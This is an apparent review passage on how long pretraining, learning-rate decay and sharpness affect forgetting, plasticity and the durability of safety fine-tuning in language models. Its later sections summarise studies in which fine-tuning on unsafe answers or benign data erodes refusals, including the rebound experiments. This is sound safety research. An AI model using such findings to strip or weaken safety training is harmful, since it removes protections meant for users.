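Another option is to lower the learning rate as usual but steer training away from sharp regions. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, did this with a method called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM first moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

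$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta + \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

It computes a new gradient at $\tilde{\theta}$ and uses it to update the original weights $\theta$. In a narrow valley, the loss is high a short distance from the bottom, so training on these gradients favours wider valleys. Each update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation.

When fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, forgetting depends on how sharply the loss curves in the direction of the change. Halving that curvature roughly halves the forgetting for a given weight change.

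The researchers pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on five datasets. They compared forgetting between models that had learned the new data equally well. When they fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on code after 192 billion tokens of pretraining, the loss on general text rose by about 0.5 with the standard optimiser and 0.1 with SAM.

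SAM gave a similar or slightly higher base-model loss, so it might have reduced forgetting simply by slowing training down, much like stopping early. Watts and colleagues checked this by comparing checkpoints with equal base-model loss, and SAM still led to less forgetting.

Two simpler changes also helped: raising the peak learning rate, even when this made the base model worse, and shortening the decay. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of the run gave the best base model, but the shortest decay tested, 5%, gave the least forgetting.

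They also applied SAM to a larger model, OLMo-2-1B. They started from a checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens and used SAM for only the final 50 billion, while the learning rate fell. Compared with the same training without SAM, forgetting was 31% lower after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% lower after another, and 35% lower after instruction data. It was no lower after fine-tuning on music data. The base model's average benchmark score was slightly lower with SAM (42.9) than without it (43.2).

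### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay is a separate setting from learning-rate decay. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \eta_t \lambda\, \theta_t,$$

where $\theta'_t$ is the result of the ordinary update and $\lambda$ sets the strength, usually 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.0004, this default shrinks the weights by 0.004% per step.

Han and colleagues pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay. At the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, the best strength for reasoning tasks after fine-tuning was 1.0, ten times the default. At this ratio, the base models also reached their lowest loss at strengths between 0.5 and 1.0, so stronger weight decay did not make them worse.

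In the overtrained model, which was trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the stronger settings raised the base-model loss from 2.6088 with the default to 2.6208 at a strength of 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0. Those are perplexity increases of about 1% and 10%. The 1.0 setting also lowered the base model's average accuracy from 61% to 56%. Both settings still gave better reasoning scores than the default after fine-tuning, and 0.3 gave the best.

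These results concern plasticity, whereas SAM mainly reduced forgetting. Greater plasticity doesn't always come with less forgetting. Han and colleagues found that some of the models that learned new tasks better also lost more of their earlier ability.

### Evidence from quantisation

Quantisation saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and rounding it to one of them changes it slightly. The model learns nothing new from this rounding, so the drop in performance fairly directly measures how sensitive the model is to small changes in its weights.

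*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) fits scaling laws in which the damage from quantisation grows with the number of pretraining tokens and shrinks with model size. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that such studies confused the effect of tokens with that of the learning rate. They quantised hundreds of checkpoints from six model families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage rose quickly at the start of pretraining, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, and then rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

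In OLMo 2, the rise was similarly gradual while the learning rate fell slowly and steep when it fell fast. However, its developers switched to higher-quality data at the same point, so the new data may have contributed to the steep rise.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained their own 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate for up to 100 billion tokens. They lowered the rate at several points to produce finished models trained on about 10 to 100 billion tokens. Four-bit quantisation damaged all of these models by similar amounts. When the researchers used a gradual cosine schedule instead, the damage grew with the number of training tokens, as earlier studies had found.

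Curvature measurements were consistent with this. While the learning rate was constant, only the largest eigenvalue rose, and only early on. When the rate fell, all the tracked eigenvalues rose together, so a weight change in almost any direction would do more damage.

They also found that keeping the learning rate constant and averaging the weights of recent checkpoints partly substitutes for decay. The averaged model was worse than the models with a lowered learning rate at full precision, but better than all of them after three-bit quantisation.

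### Does the token budget still matter?

Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their controlled runs, and the longer runs still produced more sensitive models. This suggests that decay alone isn't responsible, because models that finish at the same learning rate would then be equally sensitive, however long their pretraining. The table lists this result with the others.

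| Models | Learning-rate schedule | Type of weight change | Did damage grow with tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B, up to 10T tokens (Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues) | Constant | Quantisation | Hardly, after an early rise |
| 160M (Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues) | Constant, then lowered | Quantisation | No |
| 70M (Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues) | Constant, then lowered | Quantisation | Slowly |
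| 70M and 160M (Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues) | Lowered gradually | Quantisation | Yes |
| 15M to 90M (Springer and colleagues) | Lowered to zero | Noise and fine-tuning | Yes |
| 60M (Watts and colleagues) | Lowered gradually | Noise, fine-tuning and quantisation | Yes |

The last three rows don't rule out decay as the cause, because a longer run can also spend more time at low learning rates. If the rate falls linearly from its peak to zero, it is below a tenth of the peak for the last tenth of the run, which is 0.4 billion tokens in a run of 4 billion and 12.8 billion in a run of 128 billion. The benefit of a shorter decay suggests that the extra time at low rates matters.

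However, the models in which damage did not grow may have had too few tokens for their size. The 160-million-parameter model reached about 625 tokens per parameter, while the 60-million-parameter models reached 3,200 and the most heavily trained of Springer and colleagues' 30-million-parameter models reached about 4,300. Damage did rise slowly in the 70-million-parameter model, which was trained on the same number of tokens as the 160-million one and so had more than twice as many per parameter.

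SmolLM3 is the best evidence that the number of tokens alone isn't the cause. By 10 trillion tokens it had seen about 3,300 per parameter, more than OLMo-1B had at its inflection point, yet its sharpness and quantisation damage had changed little. But its developers lowered the learning rate only once, so we don't know whether the jump that followed would have been smaller if they had lowered it after 1 trillion tokens.

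The number of tokens and the way the learning rate is lowered probably both matter. Most of the sensitivity appears when the learning rate is lowered, and a larger token budget probably strengthens the effect in heavily overtrained models. A better test would hold the rate constant for very different lengths of time, lower it over the same number of tokens in every run, and then fine-tune the models. The 160-million-parameter experiment came close to this, but it measured only quantisation and stopped at a moderate ratio.

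### Tests on safety behaviour

Of the three pretraining remedies, only stronger weight decay has been tested on safety fine-tuning. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety examples, then scored each model's answers to 100 harmful prompts. They report that stronger weight decay improved results on this task, as it did on the others.

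This shows that a pretraining setting can affect how well a model learns safety behaviour. The researchers did not fine-tune the models a second time, so they did not test how durable that behaviour is.

Yano and colleagues tested truthfulness but not refusals, and Watts and colleagues ran no safety tests, so their results may not carry over to safety fine-tuning. SAM flattens the loss on general text before any safety training, while *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) links safety degradation to sharp directions in the aligned model. A base model that is flat overall could still become sharp in those directions during safety fine-tuning.

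Rofin and colleagues suggest pretraining without decay and lowering the learning rate only during post-training. Safety fine-tuning would then start from a flatter model, but the released model would still have gone through a decay, and by the time a customer fine-tunes it, it might be just as sharp as a model whose learning rate was lowered during pretraining. Post-training can also reduce sensitivity. In SmolLM3, quantisation damage fell during supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Measuring the base model alone is therefore not enough to predict how durable the released model's safety behaviour is.

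The safety evidence is more direct for fine-tuning with a low learning rate, a remedy that leaves pretraining unchanged. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, the harmless instruction dataset. With their initial settings, the attack success rate after training was 15.96%. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and related settings cut it to 4.62%, with similar scores for instruction following. They gave the slower-learning models extra passes over the data, so the improvement didn't come just from learning less. Keeping a running average of the weights, starting from the original model, lowered the attack success rate to about 3%. These figures are approximate because they count any reply without a standard refusal phrase as harmful.

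A low learning rate can reduce accuracy more on narrower tasks. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate generally gave better task accuracy but did much more damage to safety. Mistral-7B became substantially less safe even at the lower rate. Its safety training was already weak, and it answered 65.5% of harmful requests before this fine-tuning, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3 8B.

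None of these safety experiments varied the pretraining budget, so they don't show whether heavily overtrained models need lower learning rates to stay safe. A low learning rate, like the protective loss for opening tokens, helps only if the person fine-tuning the model chooses it. Any protection from a flatter model wouldn't depend on that choice.

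## Do language models lose the ability to learn as pretraining goes on?

The experiments on sharpness mostly measured what a model loses when its weights change. Longer pretraining might also make a model slower to learn anything new, including refusals. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and studied it in image classifiers and simulated robots before looking for it in language models.

### Loss of plasticity in earlier networks

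Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on half of a dataset until it stopped improving, then on the whole dataset. They trained a second network on the whole dataset from random weights. Both networks fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started one classified 51.7% of new images correctly, against 56.2% for the fresh one. With a different optimiser, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. Shrinking the weights and adding a little noise before the second round of training closed the gap.

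In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so a lasting fall in accuracy meant the network had become worse at learning. The networks classified up to 88% of images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse. Continually resetting a few little-used units to random values prevented the decline.

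Loss of plasticity is a decline in a model's ability to learn new tasks, unlike catastrophic forgetting, which is a decline in performance on old ones. It was unclear whether language models would lose plasticity, because they usually train on a steady mixture of text rather than a series of separate tasks.

### Testing language models on Vietnamese

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge of the AI company Zyphra looked for the effect in eight small language models. The models had between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table, which converts tokens into lists of numbers.

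Each model trained on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order. This 40-billion-token cycle was repeated up to 48 times, for a total of 1.9 trillion tokens. After each cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was new to the model every time. They chose Vietnamese because it is unrelated to the other eight languages, which limits how much a model can reuse from them.

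During each Vietnamese test, they measured the loss on unseen Vietnamese text every 95 steps and calculated the area under the resulting curve (AUC). The area is smaller when the loss falls sooner. Suppose two models both start at a loss of 6 and end at 3, with these five measurements along the way:

| Model | Loss during the test | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 6, 4, 3.2, 3, 3 | 3.84 |
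| Slow learner | 6, 5, 4, 3.4, 3 | 4.28 |

A test of the final loss would find no difference, but the slow learner's area is about 11% larger. The researchers reported each result as a percentage change from the first cycle,

$$100 \times \left(\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_k}{\mathrm{AUC}_1} - 1\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of cycles. A positive value means that the model learned Vietnamese less efficiently than it had after one cycle. However, AUC also depends on where the loss starts, so a model could score worse because it began the test with poorer predictions, even if it then improved just as fast.

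Most of the models first got better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because training on other languages helped. AUC (lower is better) fell by 0.5% in the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% in the largest. But AUC eventually began to rise in every model, and sooner in the smaller ones.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the decline as relatively small. In the three smallest models, AUC differed by about 2% between the best and worst choices of the last language before the test, and such differences were often large enough to hide the loss of plasticity. The models had become slightly less efficient at learning a language but were still quite capable of learning one.

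Some of this decline must come from the long training itself. The learning rate explains much of the rise in sensitivity, but it can't explain the decline in the same way, because the researchers raised it briefly at the start of each language and then held it constant to the end. They also reset the optimiser for each language, so its leftover state didn't cause the decline.

### When does the decline begin?

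To find the onset more precisely, the researchers tested the models more often around the point where AUC was lowest. They counted the onset in tasks, each consisting of 5 billion tokens in one language, and fitted a power law to the eight results:

$$T = 0.000013 \times P^{0.8269},$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $P$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding table. For a model with 1 billion parameters, $P^{0.8269}$ is about 27.7 million. Multiplying by 0.000013 gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

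| Parameters | Onset in tasks | Onset in tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5M (measured) | 6 | 30B | 6,100 |
| 12M (measured) | 6 | 30B | 2,500 |
| 27M (measured) | 16 | 80B | 2,900 |
| 39M (measured) | 18 | 90B | 2,300 |
| 53M (measured) | 54 | 270B | 5,000 |
| 83M (measured) | 54 | 270B | 3,200 |
| 106M (measured) | 62 | 310B | 2,900 |
| 314M (measured) | 118 | 590B | 1,900 |
| 1B (predicted) | 360 | 1.8T | 1,800 |
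| 7B (predicted) | 1,800 | 9T | 1,300 |
| 8B (predicted) | 2,010 | 10T | 1,260 |

Because the exponent is below 1, a model with ten times as many parameters reaches its onset after only 6.7 times as many tokens, so tokens per parameter at onset fall by about a third. If this trend holds for large models, a developer who scales up while keeping tokens per parameter fixed will eventually pass the onset.

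Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, about one and a half times the predicted onset for a model of that size. The onset is the point at which a model learns Vietnamese best, and the decline from there can be slow. The 27-million-parameter model reached its onset at 80 billion tokens, but it took 320 billion before its ability to learn Vietnamese fell back to where it had been after the first cycle. Even if Llama-3-8B is past its onset, it could still learn faster than one of its early checkpoints.

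The prediction is also very uncertain. A model with 8 billion parameters is about 25 times as large as the largest one tested, and the eight measurements don't follow the law closely. For the 53-million-parameter model, the law gives an onset of 32 tasks, but the researchers measured 54. Applying the standard regression formulas to their data gives a 95% range of roughly 2.6 to 39 trillion tokens for the fitted line at 8 billion parameters. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so the data don't rule out an exponent of 1. With that exponent, the onset would come at the same number of tokens per parameter in models of every size.

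The falling ratio also depends on how we count parameters. The 5-million-parameter model has another 49 million parameters in its embedding table. If we include embedding tables, the onset comes at about 550 tokens per parameter in the smallest model and 1,150 in the largest, so the ratio rises with size. Excluding the tables makes sense for predictions about large models, where they are a small share of the total, but it makes the trend among these small models less convincing.

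Applying the law to very small commercial models takes less extrapolation. Qwen3 0.6B is about twice the size of the largest model in the experiment, and the law predicts onset at around 1.2 trillion tokens. Alibaba pretrained it on more than 35 trillion. If long pretraining causes a serious loss of plasticity in any current model, it should be easiest to find in models like this one.

### Training on an unchanging mixture

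Ordinary pretraining doesn't switch languages every 5 billion tokens, and the switches themselves might have caused the decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages and ran a Vietnamese test after every 5 billion tokens. All three models again improved at first and then declined.

With a steady mixture of languages, the 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens to fall back to its first test result, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. A steady mixture may therefore slow the decline, but the baselines differ because the first test came after 5 billion tokens with the mixture and after 40 billion with alternating languages.

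A summary of Zyphra's *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning* suggests that even modern large language models may be losing plasticity as their pretraining budgets grow, with the loss generally starting after the compute-optimal number of tokens. The concern is therefore about overtrained models. The results with a constant mixture make this more plausible, but the largest model in that part of the study had only 27 million parameters.

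### Signs inside the models

Earlier research had linked loss of plasticity to several changes inside a network. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured three of these changes, and none consistently matched the decline in plasticity.

Weights often grow during long training, which can reduce the effect of each update. The average weight tended to grow in these models, but the timing did not match the decline in their ability to learn. In the 53-million-parameter model, it rose throughout the first seven cycles, while the model was still getting better at learning Vietnamese. In the 106-million-parameter model, it fell steadily between the eighth and twentieth cycles, after the decline had begun.

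Dormant units are another possible sign that a model is losing its ability to learn, because a network with more of them uses less of its capacity. The researchers counted a unit as dormant if its average activity was at most 1% of the average for its layer. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant, as did nearly 80% in one layer of the 106-million-parameter model. But the 12-million-parameter model's ability to learn kept getting worse after the fifth cycle, even though dormancy did not increase.

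They also looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that decide how much each earlier token should influence the current one. If $p_i$ is the share of attention that goes to token $i$, the entropy

$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

is high when a head spreads its attention evenly and low when it concentrates on a few tokens. The researchers called a head lazy if its average entropy was above 90% of the maximum, and collapsed if it was below 10%. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million-parameter model but less common in the 106-million-parameter one. Lazy heads increased before the decline in the 106-million-parameter model and after it in the 12-million-parameter model.

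These changes may all contribute to the problem in some models, but none of them is a reliable warning that a checkpoint has begun to lose plasticity.

*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more promising sign of lost learning ability in the output layer, which converts a model's final activations into scores for every possible next token. During training, the error signal travels back through this layer to reach the rest of the network. After long training, the layer passed on less of the signal needed for new tasks, and the models learned those tasks less well. Restoring the layer recovered part of the lost ability, and helped more where the signal had weakened more. The researchers did not test whether this explains the decline in Zyphra's models.

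### Slow learning and easy forgetting

Two groups seem to draw opposite conclusions about overtrained models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count the catastrophic overtraining that Springer and colleagues found as a loss of plasticity. They note that it began near the 1.8 trillion tokens their own law predicts for a model with 1 billion parameters. Rofin and colleagues, in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, describe overtrained models as "shifted towards plasticity", because they are sharper and learn new features and forget old ones more readily.

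Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate plasticity (how quickly a model learns new data) from sensitivity (how much its performance drops when its weights change). The Vietnamese test measures plasticity. Springer and colleagues found mainly greater sensitivity, and with more pretraining their OLMo-1B model got better at learning to answer questions about images. So it is misleading to call all of their results a loss of plasticity, and the match with the 1.8 trillion tokens is weak support for the law.

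Rofin and colleagues also measured forgetting, which is closer to sensitivity. They chose not to report how well the fine-tuned models handled new examples of the task, so their results don't show that sharper models learn better. Later checkpoints were more likely to overshoot in each training step, so a model can change a lot while learning little.

Han and colleagues measure plasticity by the score after fine-tuning, which also reflects what the model learned before fine-tuning. The score can therefore rise with longer pretraining even if the model has become slower to learn.

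The same model can learn new material slowly and forget old material easily. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) took pretraining checkpoints of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and trained them further on biomedical text. They mixed in 130 paragraphs about invented people, places and events, each shown ten times. The last checkpoints learned less of the invented material than earlier ones and lost more accuracy on six general tests. Checkpoints from about halfway through pretraining had the best results after this training.

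Kim and colleagues suggest a single cause for both problems. Each layer stores information in many separate vectors, and later checkpoints relied on fewer of them. New information would then keep overwriting the same vectors, so the model would learn less and forget more. To test this, they strengthened the less active half of the vectors in the final checkpoint. The model then learned more and forgot less, although it still did worse than a mid-pretraining checkpoint that used its vectors about as broadly.

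This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that the number of tokens is the cause. The learning rate was also lowest at the final checkpoints, which may have made them more sensitive.

The dot products used in the gradient-conflict account also show why the two measurements are separate. Ren and colleagues apply them to single tokens. The dot product of a new token's gradient with itself, times the learning rate $\eta$, is roughly how much the model learns from one small step on that token. The dot product of the same gradient with a refusal token's gradient gives the effect of that step on the refusal.

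An invented network with two weights can show both problems at once:

| Checkpoint | Gradient for new token | Gradient for refusal | Learning | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | $5\eta$ | $+\eta$ |
| Late | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | $2\eta$ | $-2\eta$ |

The late checkpoint learns less than half as much from the same step, and its refusals become less likely instead of more likely. With other gradients, a checkpoint could both learn and forget quickly, or do neither, so a researcher can't infer how quickly it forgets from how quickly it learns, or the reverse.

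### What this means for safety fine-tuning

If longer pretraining slows learning, fine-tuning on a fixed set of safety examples will produce weaker refusals. A developer could compensate by fine-tuning for longer or collecting more examples.

This could make refusals more or less durable. A customer who later fine-tunes the model for a fixed number of steps might change it less, so the refusals would last longer. But a customer who trains until the model masters a new task would need more steps, giving the refusals more time to weaken.

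Greater sensitivity is harder to compensate for. It could make later fine-tuning damage refusals as well as general ability, and more safety examples would not necessarily help, because each additional training step could further damage other abilities.

Sensitivity is probably a greater concern for safety than loss of plasticity. Zyphra's models lost little plasticity, even though they had to learn an unfamiliar language from billions of tokens. Learning to refuse is a much smaller task. Base models can already continue a refusal once it has begun, and in the LIMA experiment 13 examples were enough to teach a model to refuse some harmful requests. A slight loss of learning speed should rarely prevent a model from learning to refuse, although learning to act on intended values may require more training.

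Neither Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested safety behaviour. A study of safety behaviour would need to train every checkpoint to the same refusal rate before testing how durable the refusals are. If every checkpoint got the same amount of safety fine-tuning, one that learns slowly would start with weaker refusals and might seem to lose them more easily.

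## Does safety training wear off faster in models pretrained on more data?

Most of the evidence that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive comes from tests of general ability. The two ways of extending that evidence to safety each rely on an untested step. One team studied the question directly by safety-training several checkpoints from one pretraining run and then fine-tuning them on unsafe answers. The later checkpoints lost their safe behaviour faster at first, but the amount of pretraining is only one of several possible reasons.

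### Two inferences from sensitivity

The first inference is that longer pretraining could lead developers to make safety fine-tuning gentler. Damage to general ability grows roughly with the square of the weight change. If longer pretraining makes a model four times as sensitive to weight changes, a developer who will accept only a fixed amount of damage has to halve the change. The smaller change might affect little beyond the opening words of a refusal.

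*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher learning rates in post-training than an earlier recipe used for Llama 3.1. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had about three times as many pretraining tokens per parameter as OLMo 2 7B, so the difference in learning rates fits this inference. But the two families also differ in architecture and data, either of which could be the reason.

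Whether gentler fine-tuning makes safety training shallower is untested. Springer and colleagues showed that limiting how far the weights move can limit what a model learns, but they tested ordinary tasks, and refusing may need only a small weight change. Training Llama-2 on recovery examples, using only 256 harmful requests, made its refusals reach much further into a reply, so the kind of safety data may matter more than how far the weights move.

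The second inference is about later fine-tuning. If the model is four times as sensitive, a weight change of the same size does four times the damage to general ability, and it might also do more damage to refusals. The step from general ability to refusals is untested. Refusals may depend on directions of weight change to which the model has not become more sensitive, and safety training may itself change how sensitive the model is.

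A customer who wants to preserve general ability would have to halve the weight change too, which could cancel the extra damage to refusals. The second inference is therefore most worrying when the customer doesn't check general ability or wants to remove the refusals.

Bach and colleagues use a suitable test, a score called VISAGE. To compute it, they move a safety-tuned model's weights in 100 random directions and average how far the attack success rate stays below 100%. The test resembles the noise test for sensitivity, but it measures refusals instead of perplexity. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.5 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 67.7. After fine-tuning on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, they scored 57.0 and 52.8, respectively. No known study compares this score across pretraining budgets.

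Bach and colleagues also cite evidence that safety collapses abruptly once the weights have moved a certain distance. If so, a more sensitive model might show no extra loss of safety after mild fine-tuning but fail suddenly after slightly stronger fine-tuning. An experiment with only one strength of fine-tuning could miss this.

### Elasticity, resistance and rebound

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that a language model tends to keep the behaviour it learned from its largest body of data, the pretraining text. They call this tendency elasticity. Formally, they define an aligned model as elastic if a simple procedure can bring it back to within a fixed distance of the original model using far less data than alignment used.

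Elasticity has two parts. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour during alignment. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return quickly towards that behaviour when someone trains it in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues expect rebound to be faster the further alignment has moved the model.

Their theoretical argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a text that the model gives probability $p$, so a text with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. A model that predicts a dataset better can therefore compress it into fewer bits, so the compressed size can be used in place of the training loss.

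Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree. Every branch adds a token, and every complete response has a weight equal to its share of the dataset. They assume that a model can learn the tree only down to a certain depth, which is greater for larger models. When a model learns several datasets together, the weight of each response is an average in proportion to the datasets' sizes:

$$p^{\mathcal{D}} = \frac{\sum_i |\mathcal{D}_i|\, p^{\mathcal{D}_i}}{\sum_i |\mathcal{D}_i|}.$$

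Suppose a refusal makes up 1% of the responses in the pretraining data and all of those in the alignment data. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data, the combined share is

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 1}{1{,}001} \approx 1.1\%.$$

The alignment data hardly affect the average because there are so few of them.

### The theorem and its ratio

The theorem adds a third dataset to represent later fine-tuning. Let $\mathcal{D}_1$ be the pretraining data, $\mathcal{D}_2$ the alignment data and $\mathcal{D}_3$ the new data, and define

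$$k = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_3|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}.$$

Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be measures of how well the model compresses the first two datasets, adjusted so that they can be compared. When $k$ is very large and $l$ is very small, the theorem gives

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". So as new data are added, compression of the alignment data changes about $k$ times as fast as compression of the pretraining data.

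In practice $k$ is large. For Olmo 3 7B it is about 135 if we count all post-training data as alignment data. It is far larger in Ji and colleagues' own experiments, which used at most 10,000 examples for alignment. If each example had 100 tokens (an assumed figure), that would be 1 million tokens, and for a model pretrained on 2 trillion,

$$k = \frac{2 \times 10^{12}}{10^{6}} = 2\ \text{million}.$$

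At 3 trillion pretraining tokens, $k$ would be 3 million.

Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining and alignment datasets to two springs joined end to end. A dataset's size corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the change in the model's fit to that dataset corresponds to how far the spring stretches. Pulling on the pair applies the same force to both springs, so each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. If the pretraining spring is 135 times as stiff as the alignment spring, the alignment spring stretches 135 times as far.

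### Does the theorem predict faster loss of safety?

The theorem compares alignment data with pretraining data within one model. To tell whether safety wears off faster in a model with more pretraining, we have to compare two models, which requires the rates themselves. These appear in the last lines of the proof. For large $k$, the rate for the pretraining data shrinks in proportion to $1/k^2$, and the rate for the alignment data in proportion to $1/k$. Ten times as much pretraining data therefore makes the ratio between them ten times as large, but reduces the rate for the alignment data to a tenth.

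For a small amount of new data, the total change for the alignment data is therefore proportional to

$$\frac{l}{k} = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_3|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|} \times \frac{|\mathcal{D}_2|}{|\mathcal{D}_1|} = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_3|}{|\mathcal{D}_1|}.$$

More pretraining data makes this change smaller. In the spring analogy, a stiffer pretraining spring likewise doesn't make the alignment spring stretch further under a given pull. The theorem supports the claim that alignment is more fragile than pretraining, but it doesn't imply that longer pretraining makes alignment wear off faster.

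The sign of the adjusted measure is also a problem. Ji and colleagues define the measure as a constant minus the compressed size, so a higher value should mean better compression, but they interpret it as worse compression. By their definition, the new data would improve the model's predictions of the alignment data. This is possible when the mixture is almost entirely pretraining text, because unrelated data spread the probabilities more evenly and can make rare responses less surprising.

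A more basic problem is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets at once. Developers train on them one after another, and the most recent data have much more influence than their share of the total would suggest. In the refusal example, a model trained on the mixture would refuse about 1% of the time, whereas real safety-tuned models refuse most plainly harmful requests despite far larger values of $k$. The theorem therefore can't describe how such models lose their refusals, because a model trained on the mixture would hardly have learned to refuse. Ji and colleagues name a different assumption, about how response frequencies are distributed, as the theory's main limitation.

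The experiments are better evidence, and they don't depend on the theorem being right.

### Testing resistance on Llama models

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B on Alpaca, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and the safe answers from BeaverTails (questions with answers labelled safe or unsafe). They divided each dataset into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each part.

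They then had the checkpoints answer new prompts and trained them on one another's answers. They call it forward alignment when an earlier checkpoint is trained on a later one's answers, since this continues the alignment, and inverse alignment when a later checkpoint is trained on an earlier one's. If models resist alignment, inverse alignment should be easier than forward alignment.

Training loss was lower for inverse alignment than for forward alignment in all 27 comparisons, although sometimes only slightly. In one comparison for Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, the loss was 0.1719 for inverse alignment and 0.1721 for forward alignment. The table shows how much higher the forward loss was in comparisons of the first checkpoint with the third.

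| Base model | Alpaca | TruthfulQA | BeaverTails, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41% | 26% | 1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 28% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11% | 21% | 19% |

Llama-3-8B had by far the most pretraining of the three models. It had the largest gap on the safety data but the smallest on the other two datasets, so the results don't consistently show that more pretraining increases resistance.

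Inverse and forward alignment used different target texts, so the lower loss may also simply reflect more predictable text. If the earlier checkpoints wrote plainer or more repetitive answers, any model would reach a lower loss on them. The later checkpoint had also already passed through the state it was being trained to return to. Training both checkpoints on both sets of answers and comparing how much each improved would help separate resistance from these effects.

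### Testing rebound with safe and unsafe answers

The rebound experiments are closer to what happens when someone removes a model's safety training. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails. They then fine-tuned each model on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe answers and used a separate model to rate how harmful its replies to new questions were. In a parallel experiment, they used positive and negative IMDb film reviews and measured how often the model continued a review positively.

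Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost that safety faster when trained on unsafe examples and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer safe answers. Safety fell steeply over the first few unsafe examples and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep fall to rebound, because the model is still far from its pretrained behaviour, and the levelling off to resistance, because the model is by then close to that behaviour.

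The levelling off is weak evidence by itself, since most learning curves are steep at first and then flatten. The crossing of the curves is more informative. Starting higher gives a model further to fall, but wouldn't make it finish lower. The theorem doesn't predict the crossing either, because the amount of alignment data cancels out of the total change.

The experiment also provides little evidence about ordinary customers. Deliberately training a model on unsafe answers can make it unsafe by teaching it something new, whether or not it tends to return to its pretrained behaviour.

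Ji and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models declined faster at first and more slowly afterwards. In further tests using only the film reviews, they found the same trend with size when they replaced the second round of supervised fine-tuning with DPO, and also when they trained on negative reviews before positive ones. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rebounded too.

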